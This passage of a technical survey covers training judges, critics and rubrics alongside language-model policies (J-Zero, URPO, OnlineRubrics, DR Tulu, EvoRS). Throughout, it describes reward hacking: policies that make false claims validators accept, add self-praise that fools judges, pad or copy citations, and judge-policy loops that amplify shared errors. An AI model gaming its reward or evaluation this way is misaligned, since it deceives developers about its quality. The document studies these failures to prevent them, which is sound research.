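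In the programming task, the expected output comes from a solution written by another language model. Wu and colleagues kept only solutions that passed nearly all of the dataset's own tests, and they got similar improvements with solutions from GPT-4o. But the critic looks for inputs on which the policy's program and the stored solution disagree, whichever is wrong. It could therefore find the few inputs where the stored solution is wrong, and the policy would lose reward for a correct program.

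The policy can also exploit the validator by making false claims that the validator accepts. The biography results can't show whether this happened, because FactScore supplied both the training verdicts and the final measurement. A false claim that FactScore accepted in training would also have raised the reported score. Checking a sample of the final biographies by hand, or with a tool that uses other sources, would test this better.

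Even so, a validator that answers one narrow question, such as where someone was born, gives a policy much less to exploit than a judge that scores a whole response, because the response's tone, length and confidence don't change the correct answer. Wu and colleagues expect the method to work for stories and scientific writing too, and it could plausibly check a story's plot for contradictions. But the only validator available for a criterion such as whether the ending is moving may be another language model, which would have its own faults that the policy and the critic could exploit.

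## Letting the judge improve from signals the models produce themselves

RARO's expert answers, Cooper's rule and RLAC's validator all supply outside evidence throughout training, so these methods are limited to tasks where such evidence exists. Without it, a developer could train the judge on labels the models produce. New labels would then require only computing time, and the judge could keep improving after the policy had outgrown the human labels. But the judge and the policy could come to share an error. With no outside evidence to reveal it, the developer could mistake rising scores for progress.

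In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues used one language model as both policy and judge. The model scored its own answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for the next round of training. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, people still designed the tasks. The obvious weakness is that the judge labels its own training data.

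### J-Zero

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, try to avoid this weakness by inferring each label from how the models produced the two responses. They train three models together. A *challenger* writes tasks, a *solver* (the policy) answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The challenger and solver start from the same pretrained Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters in the main analysis. The judge starts as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series. Each iteration has three stages:

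1. The challenger trains for 5 steps. Its reward rises as the judge's scores for the solver's answers fall, with deductions for repetitive tasks.
2. The solver trains for 15 steps to raise the judge's score, using the tasks on which its answers vary most in score.
3. The judge trains for 8 steps on new preference pairs, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

In half of the new pairs, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the solver's answer is labeled "preferred" because only the solver has been trained to answer well. The judge also needs examples of answers better than the solver's, so for the other half, the challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer is labeled "preferred" over the solver's ordinary answer. For example, the challenger split a task about a family trip to Paris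 into transport, hotels, activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary.

To check the labels, Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in training, to pick the better response in each pair. It agreed with 87.9 per cent of the solver-over-challenger labels in the first iteration and about 66 per cent later, when the tasks had become hard for both models. For the combined answers, agreement was only 21.1 per cent in the first iteration, but it passed 50 per cent in the fourth and later reached 70 to 80 per cent. Since each type supplies half of the pairs, only about 55 per cent of all labels were right in the first iteration, little better than chance. The judge probably withstood these errors because it was already competent and each iteration changed it only slightly.

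#### What updating the judge added

The table shows average benchmark scores. The open-ended benchmarks cover everyday requests, difficult prompts and creative writing.

| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Without combined answers | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Without solver-over-challenger pairs | 53.68 | 19.55 |
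| Full J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The version with a frozen judge kept up with the full system for three iterations and then levelled off, while the full system improved through all ten. The frozen-judge version finished 1.66 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones, but it still achieved most of the total improvement on both.

Chu and colleagues believe the solver reached the limit of what the frozen judge could tell apart. *EvoRS* described this problem, which is separate from reward hacking. The experiment also can't show how well J-Zero resists exploitation over a long run, because the team stopped each run when either average began to fall.

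The benefit varied with the models. Training with a frozen 3-billion-parameter Skywork judge gave a score of 19.58 on open-ended tasks, 3.21 points higher than with the larger frozen judge. That difference was nearly three-quarters as large as the gain from updating the larger judge. When the challenger and solver started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, the full method raised the open-ended score by only 0.35 points.

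#### Whether the evaluators are independent

Chu and colleagues describe J-Zero as using no external data, but the Skywork judge had already learned from preference data that people and AI models curated, so the method does rely on outside data, though only at the start.

They also require that the judge's labels not depend on its own scores. The solver-over-challenger pairs meet this requirement only in part, because the solver learned from those scores. If the judge overrates bullet points, the solver will use more of them than the challenger, and the next batch of labels will favour bullet points again.

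The final evaluation is more independent because the checkable tasks have known answers and two models from outside the loop, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, scored the open-ended ones. But the Qwen evaluator belongs to the same family as the solver, and either evaluator may share biases with the Skywork judge. Chu and colleagues report no human evaluation, and they used the benchmark averages to decide which checkpoint to keep. The 1.66-point gain on checkable tasks is smaller than the open-ended gain but better supported.

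Length is a particular concern because an answer assembled from several parts is likely to be longer than an ordinary one. In *SCOPE* (2026), a self-play system with a fixed judge, answers kept growing unless the developers controlled their length. Some results suggest that J-Zero's judge did not simply learn to reward longer or more polished text. On RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 85.08 to 89.85 per cent on the hard pairs, where the better response is written more plainly than the worse one. The largest improvement was on AlpacaEval, the everyday-request benchmark, which adjusts for length.

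### URPO

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, use a single model as both "player" and "referee", as Yuan and colleagues did, but they also give it outside evidence throughout training. Each batch mixes three kinds of data:

- For *preference data*, the model reads several existing responses to a prompt and writes a score for each. Its reward depends on how well its ranking matches the recorded one.
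- For *verifiable problems*, mostly in maths with some coding, a rule checks the model's answer.
- For *open instructions*, the model writes eight answers, reads them all together and scores them. Those scores become the rewards.

GRPO trains the model on all three. The reward for ranking is Kendall's rank correlation:

(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

Suppose the recorded ranking is A, B, C and the model gives them 7, 8 and 4 points. The model orders two of the three pairs correctly and reverses A and B, so the reward is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The reward ranges from −1 for a fully reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

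Lu and colleagues left out the open instructions for the first 100 steps so that the model would learn to judge before it had to score its own answers. They compared several data mixtures on Qwen2.5-7B, using equal amounts of each kind of data in a mixture. A dash marks a result they didn't report.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | Maths average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
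| Verifiable + open | – | – | 62.39 |
| Preference + open | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| Preference + verifiable | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| All three | 44.84 | 35.66 | – |

In URPO, the preference data did most to make the model a good judge. Without it, the RewardBench score rose by only 5 points, even though the model practised on checkable problems and scored its own answers. Wang and colleagues cite this result in their warning about co-evolution, but it comes from one data mixture and one base model, and the judge stayed weak but did not get worse.

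The verifiable problems mainly improved maths. They may also have helped with judging, since a separate judge trained only on preferences scored 83.55 on RewardBench, compared with 85.15 for the model trained on both preferences and verifiable problems. The open instructions greatly improved everyday answers, raising the AlpacaEval score from 31.43 to 44.84. However, about 10 of those 13 points only recovered what the model had lost by training on the other two kinds of data alone.

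The model that scored 85.15 never judged its own answers during training, because its training mixture contained no open instructions. Lu and colleagues nevertheless present the score as evidence that a judge improves by judging its own answers. Without a RewardBench score for the full mixture, the experiment doesn't establish that self-scoring improved the judge.

The full URPO system produced a better policy than a separately trained, frozen judge of the same type. The policy scored 44.84 against 42.24 on AlpacaEval, and 16.46 against 12.08 on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. URPO is partly anchored, because recorded rankings and checkable answers correct the model throughout training. But the rankings cover responses collected beforehand, so they may not correct habits the policy develops later.

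### Critics rewarded for useful advice

A judge's score measures how good a response is but doesn't show the policy how to improve it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) train a critic to write advice that the policy uses to revise its response.

They first found that better-looking advice does not reliably produce better revisions. For one martial-arts story, a 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, rivalry, climax and ending, but the 8-billion-parameter policy carried out only isolated parts. A smaller critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and the policy made most of them.

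Their reward, TAIScore, therefore depends on what the policy does with the advice. A fixed outside model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the prompt, the first response, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the policy followed it, whether that aspect improved and whether the result still fits the prompt. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. Each training round has two parts:

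1. The critic writes four critiques of the same response and the policy revises the response under each one. GRPO makes the critiques with higher TAIScores more likely.
2. The updated critic advises the policy on new prompts. Where gpt-oss-120B prefers the revision without having seen the critique, DPO trains the policy to write the revised version directly.

Kim and colleagues started both the critic and the policy from Qwen3-8B and ran three rounds. WritingBench measures writing quality, and the last column gives the share of expected key points that the policy's research reports covered.

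| Critic | WritingBench | Key points covered |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 72.33 | 71.93% |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | 73.46% |
| Trained with TAIScore, then fixed | 75.96 | 75.21% |
| Co-evolving | 76.72 | 76.14% |

The policy trained with co-evolution scored 0.76 points higher on WritingBench than the one trained with the fixed critic. Three students also compared the two policies' responses to 50 writing prompts without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the co-evolved policy on 36 prompts and the fixed-critic policy on 5, with most of the rest tied. The students' judgments are better evidence than the small difference in scores, because people played no part in the training.

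However, updating the critic may not explain all of the improvement. In the co-evolving run, the policy trained three times, each time on revisions of its latest responses. With the fixed critic, it trained once on the same total number of pairs, all from the original policy. Training the policy for three rounds with a fixed critic would separate the two effects.

The critic that gives the advice is trained alongside the policy, but the reward comes from gpt-oss-120B. That model is in effect the judge, and its parameters and rubric never change, so the critic and policy could learn to exploit its errors together. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked revisions in the same order as gpt-oss-120B in 77.9 per cent of the comparisons where neither model gave a tie. But those revisions came from the models before training, so the check doesn't cover behaviour that emerged later.

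### How a shared error grows

The survey by Wang and colleagues attributes the risk of shared shortcuts to the information a score leaves out. A judge reduces many qualities to one number, so a sound argument and an invented one that reads equally well can get the same score. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce, and a judge that adapts to the policy without outside evidence may not stop this.

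A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy gives advice in short replies, each with room for one extra sentence, either a relevant warning or a compliment. The warning makes the reply better (true quality 1), while the compliment adds nothing (true quality 0). At first, the policy writes each half the time. The judge is slightly biased and prefers the reply with the compliment in 55 per cent of comparisons.

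With no new human labels, the developer assumes that training improves the policy and labels each new reply as better than one from the original policy. Each round then has two steps:

1. Policy training multiplies the odds of a compliment by the judge's odds of preferring one. This follows from the best-policy formula in the previous section, with τ = 1 and the KL penalty measured from the latest policy.
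2. The developer refits the judge to the new pairs. Only pairs with one warning and one compliment show which is better. If the policy now writes compliments with probability p, the compliment is in the "preferred" reply in a share p of those pairs, because the original policy wrote each sentence equally often. The judge therefore learns to prefer compliments with probability p.

In the first round, the odds of a compliment go from 1 to 0.55/0.45 = 1.22. After that, the judge's odds match the policy's, so each round squares them. Agreement in the table is the chance that the policy and the judge, each choosing once, pick the same sentence.

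| Round | Policy writes a compliment | Judge prefers the compliment | Agreement | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 55% | 50.0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 50.5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 52.0% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 69% | 69% | 57.3% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 83% | 83% | 72.1% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 92.5% | 0.04 |

True quality has almost disappeared, even though the rising agreement looks like success. If the judge had initially preferred warnings 55 per cent of the time, the same procedure would have raised true quality to 0.96. The loop amplifies whichever preference the judge starts with. A real judge is right about some features and wrong about others, so overall quality could improve for a while even as a few bad habits spread.

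Human labels would break the loop. If the developer fits the judge after round 4 to labels from people who prefer the warning 80 per cent of the time, the share of compliments falls from 83 to 55 per cent in one round and to 24 per cent in the next. If the developer waits until after round 5, the same correction takes three rounds to bring the share down to 28 per cent.

J-Zero's solver-over-challenger pairs resemble the pairs in this example, with the challenger in place of the original policy. J-Zero's combined answers may counteract some errors, and the RM-Bench results show no sign of collapse within ten iterations. But if the judge overrates a feature that the solver has learned to produce, the solver-over-challenger pairs will tend to reinforce the error.

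*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) considers a single model that both writes and judges answers. It proves that a small training step that improves the answers also improves the judging if both require similar changes to the model's parameters. When the model's self-rewards are noisy, the same connection can make the judging worse. The proof covers only one training step and doesn't establish that the errors must build up over many rounds.

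Some experiments do show a collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, describes several systems that rewarded the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In one of them, accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent while the reward rose. Stabilising methods that used no outside signal delayed such collapses but could not correct a majority that was consistently wrong. In one study, labelling 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

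### When judging is easier than producing

But the judge and policy may not share every weakness, because recognising good work may be easier than producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that a writer has to search through a vast number of possible texts, while a judge only has to assess one. It predicts a larger difference in creative work, which has to be both good and new.

There is some evidence that language models can judge outputs they cannot produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that language models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, without being able to generate them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. A judge with that ability could teach the policy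 something new without human labels.

But judging isn't always easier. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that producing a correct answer gets easier as the share of acceptable answers grows, and can become easier than deciding whether a borderline answer is correct. This seems to contradict the claim about creative work, since a story prompt has countless acceptable responses, but both can be true because the difficulty of writing a story depends on the standard. Most language models can write an acceptable story, but few can write an excellent one, so judging has a greater advantage over writing when the standard is well above what the policy usually writes.

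The judge must also be able to detect errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested judges that had no reference answers. Over five rounds of self-play, the judge's score stayed near 0.9 while accuracy on new questions hardly changed. After one round, the original 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 89 per cent of the policy's wrong answers, up from 65 per cent, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed. Two judges from other model families also accepted more of them, rising from 48 to 57 per cent and from 76 to 92 per cent. The effect was weaker with a Llama model whose judge initially accepted only 13 per cent of its wrong answers.

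An advantage in judging ordinary responses therefore doesn't guarantee that self-training is safe, because training pushes the policy towards responses that the judge gets wrong. The advantage is safer to rely on when an outside check has already removed the worst responses. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a policy that writes software compares two of its own attempts only if both pass the tests, and picks the one with better debugging and editing. Its choices agreed moderately with those of an outside model, with an F1 score of about 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect), and agreement declined somewhat late in training. The policy still improved, and mistaken choices did limited harm because both attempts had passed the tests.

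## Changing the judge's written criteria during training

Most of the methods so far retrain the judge's parameters. If the judge is a language model applying a written rubric, a developer can instead revise the rubric as the policy changes. A revision needs no preference pairs and takes effect on the next batch, and anyone can check it because it is in plain language.

A typical rubric gives each criterion a weight, which is negative for faults. The judge grades how well the response meets each criterion, usually 0 or 1 and sometimes 0.5, and the reward is

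reward = Σ (weight × grade) / Σ (positive weights)

Revising the rubric can add a missing criterion or reword one that the policy has learned to exploit, but it can't correct a judge that misreads the response. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, separates the question of whether a rubric is well constructed from the question of whether the judge applies it faithfully.

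*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compared several language models' grades with human ones. The models had an average AUC of 0.81 on everyday requests and 0.77 on expert science questions. AUC is the chance that a grader ranks a case that meets a criterion above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

They also describe an earlier finding that policies learned to praise their own responses with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the judge to accept the advice as relevant. The relevance criterion was sound, but the judge applied it badly. Adding a criterion against self-praise would stop that trick but leave the judge open to similar ones. Fixing the judge itself requires a better model or retraining. Some researchers alternate between retraining the judge and training the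 model that writes the rubric.

### How one repair leads to the next exploit

Suppose a developer trains a policy to write research reports with two criteria: the report answers the question (weight 3), and it cites at least five sources (weight 2). The policy might produce any of four reports:

- A answers the question and cites three sources, all of which support its claims.
- B is the same report with three irrelevant citations added.
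- C is the same report with three added citations that are on the right topic but don't support the sentences they follow.
- D consists of sentences copied from five sources and only half answers the question.

The table shows each report's reward under the original rubric and three revisions, assuming that the judge grades correctly.

| Rubric | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
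| Adds −3 for an irrelevant source | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Changes this to −3 for a source that doesn't support its sentence | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Also replaces "at least five sources" with "every main claim has a supporting source" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The first revision stops the irrelevant citations, but the policy can switch to sources that only look relevant. The second stops that too, but copying then scores highest because a copied sentence always matches its source. Both revisions keep the requirement for five sources, which created the incentive to pad. Only the last revision removes that requirement and makes the honest report score highest.

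Even then, the judge needs information about what the sources contain. If it reads only the report, the policy can misdescribe a source and still get a full score. The policy could also make fewer claims, as it did against the frozen critic in the biography experiment.

### Adding criteria from the policy's current outputs

In the example, the developer noticed each exploit and wrote the repair. OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, automates this by comparing responses. At each training step:

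1. The current policy and a comparison policy each write eight responses to a prompt. The comparison policy is either the original one or the one from the previous step.
2. For each of the eight pairs, a language model, o3-mini, lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria.
3. The system merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
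4. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the responses on the human-written and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with a bound on the error in each policy update:

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ S · (total weight of the missing criteria)

Here g_true is the average update a complete rubric would produce, g_rubric is the one the current rubric produces, and S depends on how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its parameters. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 5 and the system adds one with a weight of 3, the upper bound on the error falls by 60 per cent. But the bound assumes that the judge grades every listed criterion correctly and that the new criterion belongs in the rubric at that weight.

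Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way, with the previous step's policy used for comparison during training, had a win rate of 55.0 per cent on AlpacaEval, against 46.4 per cent when trained with the human-written rubrics alone. Adjusting for length narrows the gap to 30.4 against 28.0. The untrained policy scored 28.2 on the adjusted measure, so training with the human-written rubrics alone did not improve it, and much of their apparent benefit probably came from longer answers. On held-out prompts graded only by human-written criteria, OnlineRubrics added 2.2 points for everyday requests and 2.3 for science questions.

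Comparing responses seems to matter. When o3-mini wrote criteria from single responses by the original policy, the unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate was only 48.1 per cent.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for research reports but gives the rubric writer outside evidence. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads web search results for each question and writes criteria that stay in the rubric throughout. At each training step, it reads the policy's reports and the material the policy found, then adds criteria that reward newly discovered information or penalise faults. One such fault is copying retrieved text word for word to improve citation accuracy, as in report D above. After grading, the system drops any added criterion on which all the reports got the same grade. It keeps a fixed number of the rest, choosing those with the most varied grades.

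In a small test with one question, the policy unexpectedly began putting Python code in a literature survey. The system added criteria against irrelevant code, and such code became less common.

Reinforcement learning raised the policy's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. In a shorter comparison, removing the evolving criteria lowered the score by at most 2 points, though the gap was still widening. The search-based starting rubric therefore probably contributed more to the improvement than the later additions did.

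Shao and colleagues also found that the models with the highest training reward did not always do best on the benchmarks. They suggest that the policy may have learned the training judge's particular preferences. New criteria wouldn't necessarily remove those preferences, because the same judge still grades the responses.

### Rewriting the whole prompt

*Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Policy Optimization, in which a separate "meta-reward model" refines the judge's prompt throughout policy training. This is meant to reduce both reward hacking and the labour of writing judging prompts by hand.

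The judge's prompt can contain scoring instructions as well as criteria, so rewriting it can change how strictly the judge grades. For instance, a developer could tell the judge to give scores above 8 only to reports whose sources it has checked. But some repairs require changing the calculation that combines several grades into one reward, which isn't part of the prompt.

### Changing how the reward is calculated

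*EvoRS* also allows changes to how the criterion scores are combined. Suppose a response with invented statistics averages 0.9 on five quality criteria. Adding a sixth criterion on which it scores 0 lowers the average only to 0.75, which may still beat an honest but plainer response. Multiplying the original average by a penalty factor of 0.4 instead lowers it to 0.36.

The judge's scoring method also affects how much it rewards tricks. On 20 writing samples that faked authority or used similar tricks, the average score was 0.96 with a checklist, 0.71 with graded scores and 0.42 when the judge deducted points for flaws.

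EvoRS represents the reward system as a graph in which some nodes score the response and others combine the scores. A language model called the designer, here GPT-5.4, may change the criteria, the scoring method or the way scores combine. It can't change the judge's parameters, and the graph may have at most ten nodes. Every five policy steps, the system does the following:

1. The designer reads recent responses and the scores that each node gave them, then identifies the main fault and its likely source. If the evidence is unclear, it changes nothing.
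2. It proposes several small edits that would repair the fault in different ways.
3. The software rescores the same recent responses with the current reward system and with each edited version. By default it uses responses to 12 prompts, three each with low scores, high scores, widely varying scores and no special selection.
4. It rejects an edited version that fails to run, lowers any of six reliability measures by 0.05 or more, or leaves too little difference between scores.
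5. It adopts the remaining version that best corrects the fault without disturbing the scores of sound responses. If none improves on the current system, nothing changes.

The diagnosis comes first because one symptom can have different causes. If all responses to a prompt score about the same, the criteria may be too general, or the judge may be giving nearly everything a high mark. Better criteria would fix the first problem, but the second needs a different scoring method.

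In one writing run, the designer noticed that responses with unfilled placeholders and word-count labels still scored well. At step 15, the system added a penalty for such leftovers that multiplies the rest of the score and can only lower it. It later tightened the penalty several times. At step 60, it rejected an edit meant to catch text that mixed writing systems, because the edit also penalized legitimate technical writing.

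#### Three measures of a reward system

The study measures three ways in which a reward system can fail:

- *Validity* fails when the policy earns reward through shortcuts. The measure is the hacking rate, the share of outputs that contain a shortcut from a fixed list. For writing, the list covers faked authority, claims to have met the instructions, and pursuit of one visible quality at the expense of the task. For roleplay, it covers dramatic padding, counted per turn.
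- *Coverage* fails when the reward system overlooks a serious fault. The measure is the share of outputs with at least one such fault, such as an unfilled placeholder in writing or a contradiction of the scene in roleplay.
- *Informativeness* fails when the rewards no longer separate responses to the same prompt. The measure is the variance of those rewards.

The researchers compiled the lists of shortcuts and faults from the untrained policy's outputs before comparing methods. A language model then checked every method's outputs without being told which method had produced them. The designer had no access to the lists, so it couldn't copy its penalties from them.

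However, the designer's advice for writing runs lists faked authority, self-certification and "dimension coupling" as the patterns to treat as hacking, and these closely match the three on the hidden list. The system may have discovered them itself, since it gathers some of its advice during training, but the overlap still makes the hacking rate a less independent test than it first appears.

#### Results for writing and roleplay

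The policy was Qwen3-4B, and a fixed Qwen3.5-27B model scored its responses. Three other language models judged final quality on WritingBench and CoSER, a roleplay benchmark. In the table, lower is better for hacking and serious faults.

| Reward system | Writing quality | Writing hacking | Writing faults | Roleplay quality | Roleplay hacking | Roleplay faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 27.8% | 60.9 | 6.1% | 13.0% |
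| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 21.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| One fixed rubric per prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 29.5% | 60.0 | 8.5% | 22.0% |
| Evolving criteria (DR Tulu's method) | 56.2 | 11.0% | 23.9% | 59.6 | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| New criteria for each pair (OpenRS) | 56.4 | 10.1% | 31.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% | 15.5% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 19.9% | 65.7 | 5.3% | 10.0% |

EvoRS's improvement in writing quality over the other methods is too small to be convincing. EvoRS won 502 prompt-by-prompt comparisons against the fixed prompt-specific rubrics and lost 463, a split that could easily arise by chance. The difference in hacking is larger. Both kinds of fixed rubric nearly doubled the hacking rate, the dynamic rubrics raised it less, and EvoRS brought it slightly below its starting level.

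The roleplay results are much stronger. Every other reward system left the policy worse than before training, while EvoRS improved it by 4.8 points and beat the fixed per-prompt rubric in 145 of 194 dialogues. EvoRS also reduced repetition, which can be measured without a judge by counting repeated sentences. The repetition rate was 7.0 per cent before training, 15.8 per cent with the fixed per-prompt rubric and 1.1 per cent with EvoRS.

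For informativeness, the variance in writing was 0.0025 with EvoRS, compared with 0.0010 and 0.0014 for the fixed rubrics. More variance isn't always better, because large differences between scores help only if they favour the better response. In roleplay, one of the dynamic methods had more than twice the variance of EvoRS and much lower quality.

When the researchers let the designer change only the criteria, roleplay quality dropped from 65.7 to 61.2, which suggests that the other kinds of edit were useful. They also trained a new policy from the start with EvoRS's final reward system. Its roleplay quality was only 60.6, so the order of the changes seems to matter. But in writing, the hacking rate with that fixed system was 5.4 per cent, slightly below the 6.5 per cent with EvoRS. A fixed rule may work just as well against shortcuts that developers already know to penalise.

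### When the rubric grows

If every exploit adds a criterion, the rubric takes more computation to apply and the original criteria lose influence. In Rezaei and colleagues' study, the human-written rubrics for everyday requests average about 10 criteria. If eight more criteria with the same average weight were added, the human-written ones would account for about 57 per cent of the score. OnlineRubrics avoids further growth by discarding its new criteria after each step and writing new ones.

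DR Tulu's rule of keeping the criteria with the most varied grades limits their number but can remove a criterion that worked. Once no report contains irrelevant citations, the criterion against them gives every report the same grade, and the system removes it. This does no harm at first, since GRPO learns only from differences within a group. But if the policy starts adding irrelevant citations again, the system has to discover the problem again. RARO's policy cycled through old tricks in a similar way when its judge trained without saved answers. Developers could keep the retired criteria and occasionally check a few outputs against them.

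### When criteria conflict

New criteria may also conflict with old ones. One that rewards detailed evidence can conflict with another that rewards brevity, and their weights determine which prevails. In OnlineRubrics, the language model o3-mini sets the weights of the new criteria, so its choices determine the outcome without anyone having agreed to it.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a way for people to settle it by comparing responses, which is often easier than choosing numbers. Let w be the weight on evidence and 1 − w the weight on brevity. Suppose an editor prefers a response that is 0.5 better on evidence and 0.25 worse on brevity. Then

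0.5w − 0.25(1 − w) > 0, so w > 1/3

If the editor rejects another response that is 0.25 better on evidence and 0.5 worse on brevity, then w must also be below 2/3. If a later choice required w to be above 0.8, no weighted sum of these criteria could reproduce all three choices. The study inferred weights this way for 80 evaluators, using between one and eight early comparisons from each, and concluded that the weights still need a separate check for errors.

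### Who approves a change

OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu and EvoRS all change the reward without human approval. A person could practically review each change in EvoRS, because the reward can change at only 24 points in a 120-step run. OnlineRubrics writes about eight criteria for each of 3,364 prompts on each of three passes through the data, or roughly 80,000 in total, so people could check only a sample.

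The automatic tests in EvoRS are useful, since removing the option to reject every edit lowered roleplay quality by 1.8 points. But they mainly check that scores remain stable and distinct. Whether the designer correctly identified a fault depends largely on the judgment of GPT-5.4, which may share some of the judge's biases. A person who approves edits supplies outside evidence about whether the fault is real. This reviewer should probably see the responses whose scores an edit changes most, because a criterion can sound sensible and still penalise good work, as the one for mixed writing systems did.

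## Scheduling the updates and detecting failure

Whichever method is used to update the judge, a developer has to decide when to update each model and how to detect that training has gone wrong. Both are harder than with a fixed judge, because every judge update changes what the policy is trained toward and what the judge's scores mean.

### Why two learners can circle

A game with two variables shows how two learners can fail to converge even when each responds sensibly to the other. Let x be how much the policy overuses some feature of its writing, such as reassuring phrases, with negative values meaning it uses the feature too little. Let y be the extra reward the judge gives for that feature, with negative values meaning a penalty. Both are zero at the equilibrium.

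The policy tries to raise f(x, y) = xy and the judge tries to lower it. With steps of size 0.1, the updates are

new x = x + 0.1y

new y = y − 0.1x

Suppose x = 0 and y = 1 at the start, so the judge rewards a habit that the policy doesn't yet overuse. The policy begins to overuse it and the judge lowers the reward, but overuse is at its peak when the reward reaches zero. The judge therefore starts to penalise the habit, the policy overcorrects and uses it too little, and the judge starts rewarding it again. One full cycle takes about 63 steps.

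If both players update at once from the old values, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. The distance from equilibrium is the square root of that sum, so over 500 steps it grows by a factor of 1.01²⁵⁰ ≈ 12. If the players alternate, the judge updates using the new x. The quantity x² + y² + 0.1xy then stays constant, so the players circle the equilibrium at almost the same distance.

Adding a pull towards zero of strength 0.1 to both players changes the simultaneous updates to

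new x = x + 0.1(y − 0.1x)

new y = y − 0.1(x + 0.1y)

Each step now multiplies x² + y² by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, and the players spiral inwards.

| Updates | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 12.0 |
| Alternating | 0.98 to 1.03 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Simultaneous, with the pull | 0.61 | 0.08 |

In real training, updates are simultaneous when both models learn from the same batch, each using the other's version from before the update. They alternate when the judge learns from outputs of the newly updated policy. The pull corresponds to a KL penalty on the policy and a similar restraint on the judge, such as a penalty for moving away from its earlier parameters.

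The comparison with a KL penalty is imperfect, because that penalty pulls the policy towards its starting point and nobody knows where the equilibrium is. If the game instead pulls each player towards its starting value, the players settle about 0.1 from the equilibrium, and the policy still slightly overuses the habit.

The game also omits human labels and sampling noise. Training on human labels pulls the judge's estimate of the habit towards its true value, whatever the policy is doing. Real updates are also computed from small samples, and the resulting random errors accumulate and move the estimate away from that value, because alternation alone does not remove them.

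### Alternating updates inside the judge

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses alternation to train Rubric-ARM, a judge made of two models. A rubric writer produces criteria for a prompt, and a grader uses them to pick the better of two responses. Both models start from Qwen3-8B and first learn from synthetic examples. In reinforcement learning, both earn a reward when the grader's choice matches the preference in the data, and the grader earns an extra reward for working through every criterion in the required format.

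Training has three rounds, each on a different part of the data. In each round, the grader trains while the rubric writer stays frozen, and then they swap. Xu and colleagues alternate because updating both at once gives each model a moving target, which they say makes training unstable.

Their mathematical argument concerns how noisy each model's updates are. Let p be the chance that the grader chooses correctly under a given rubric, and let u be the direction of change that would make a model's sampled output more likely. Then

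variance of the grader's update, with the rubric fixed = p(1 − p)‖u_grader‖²

variance of the writer's update = average of p(1 − p)‖u_writer‖² + variance of p·u_writer across rubrics

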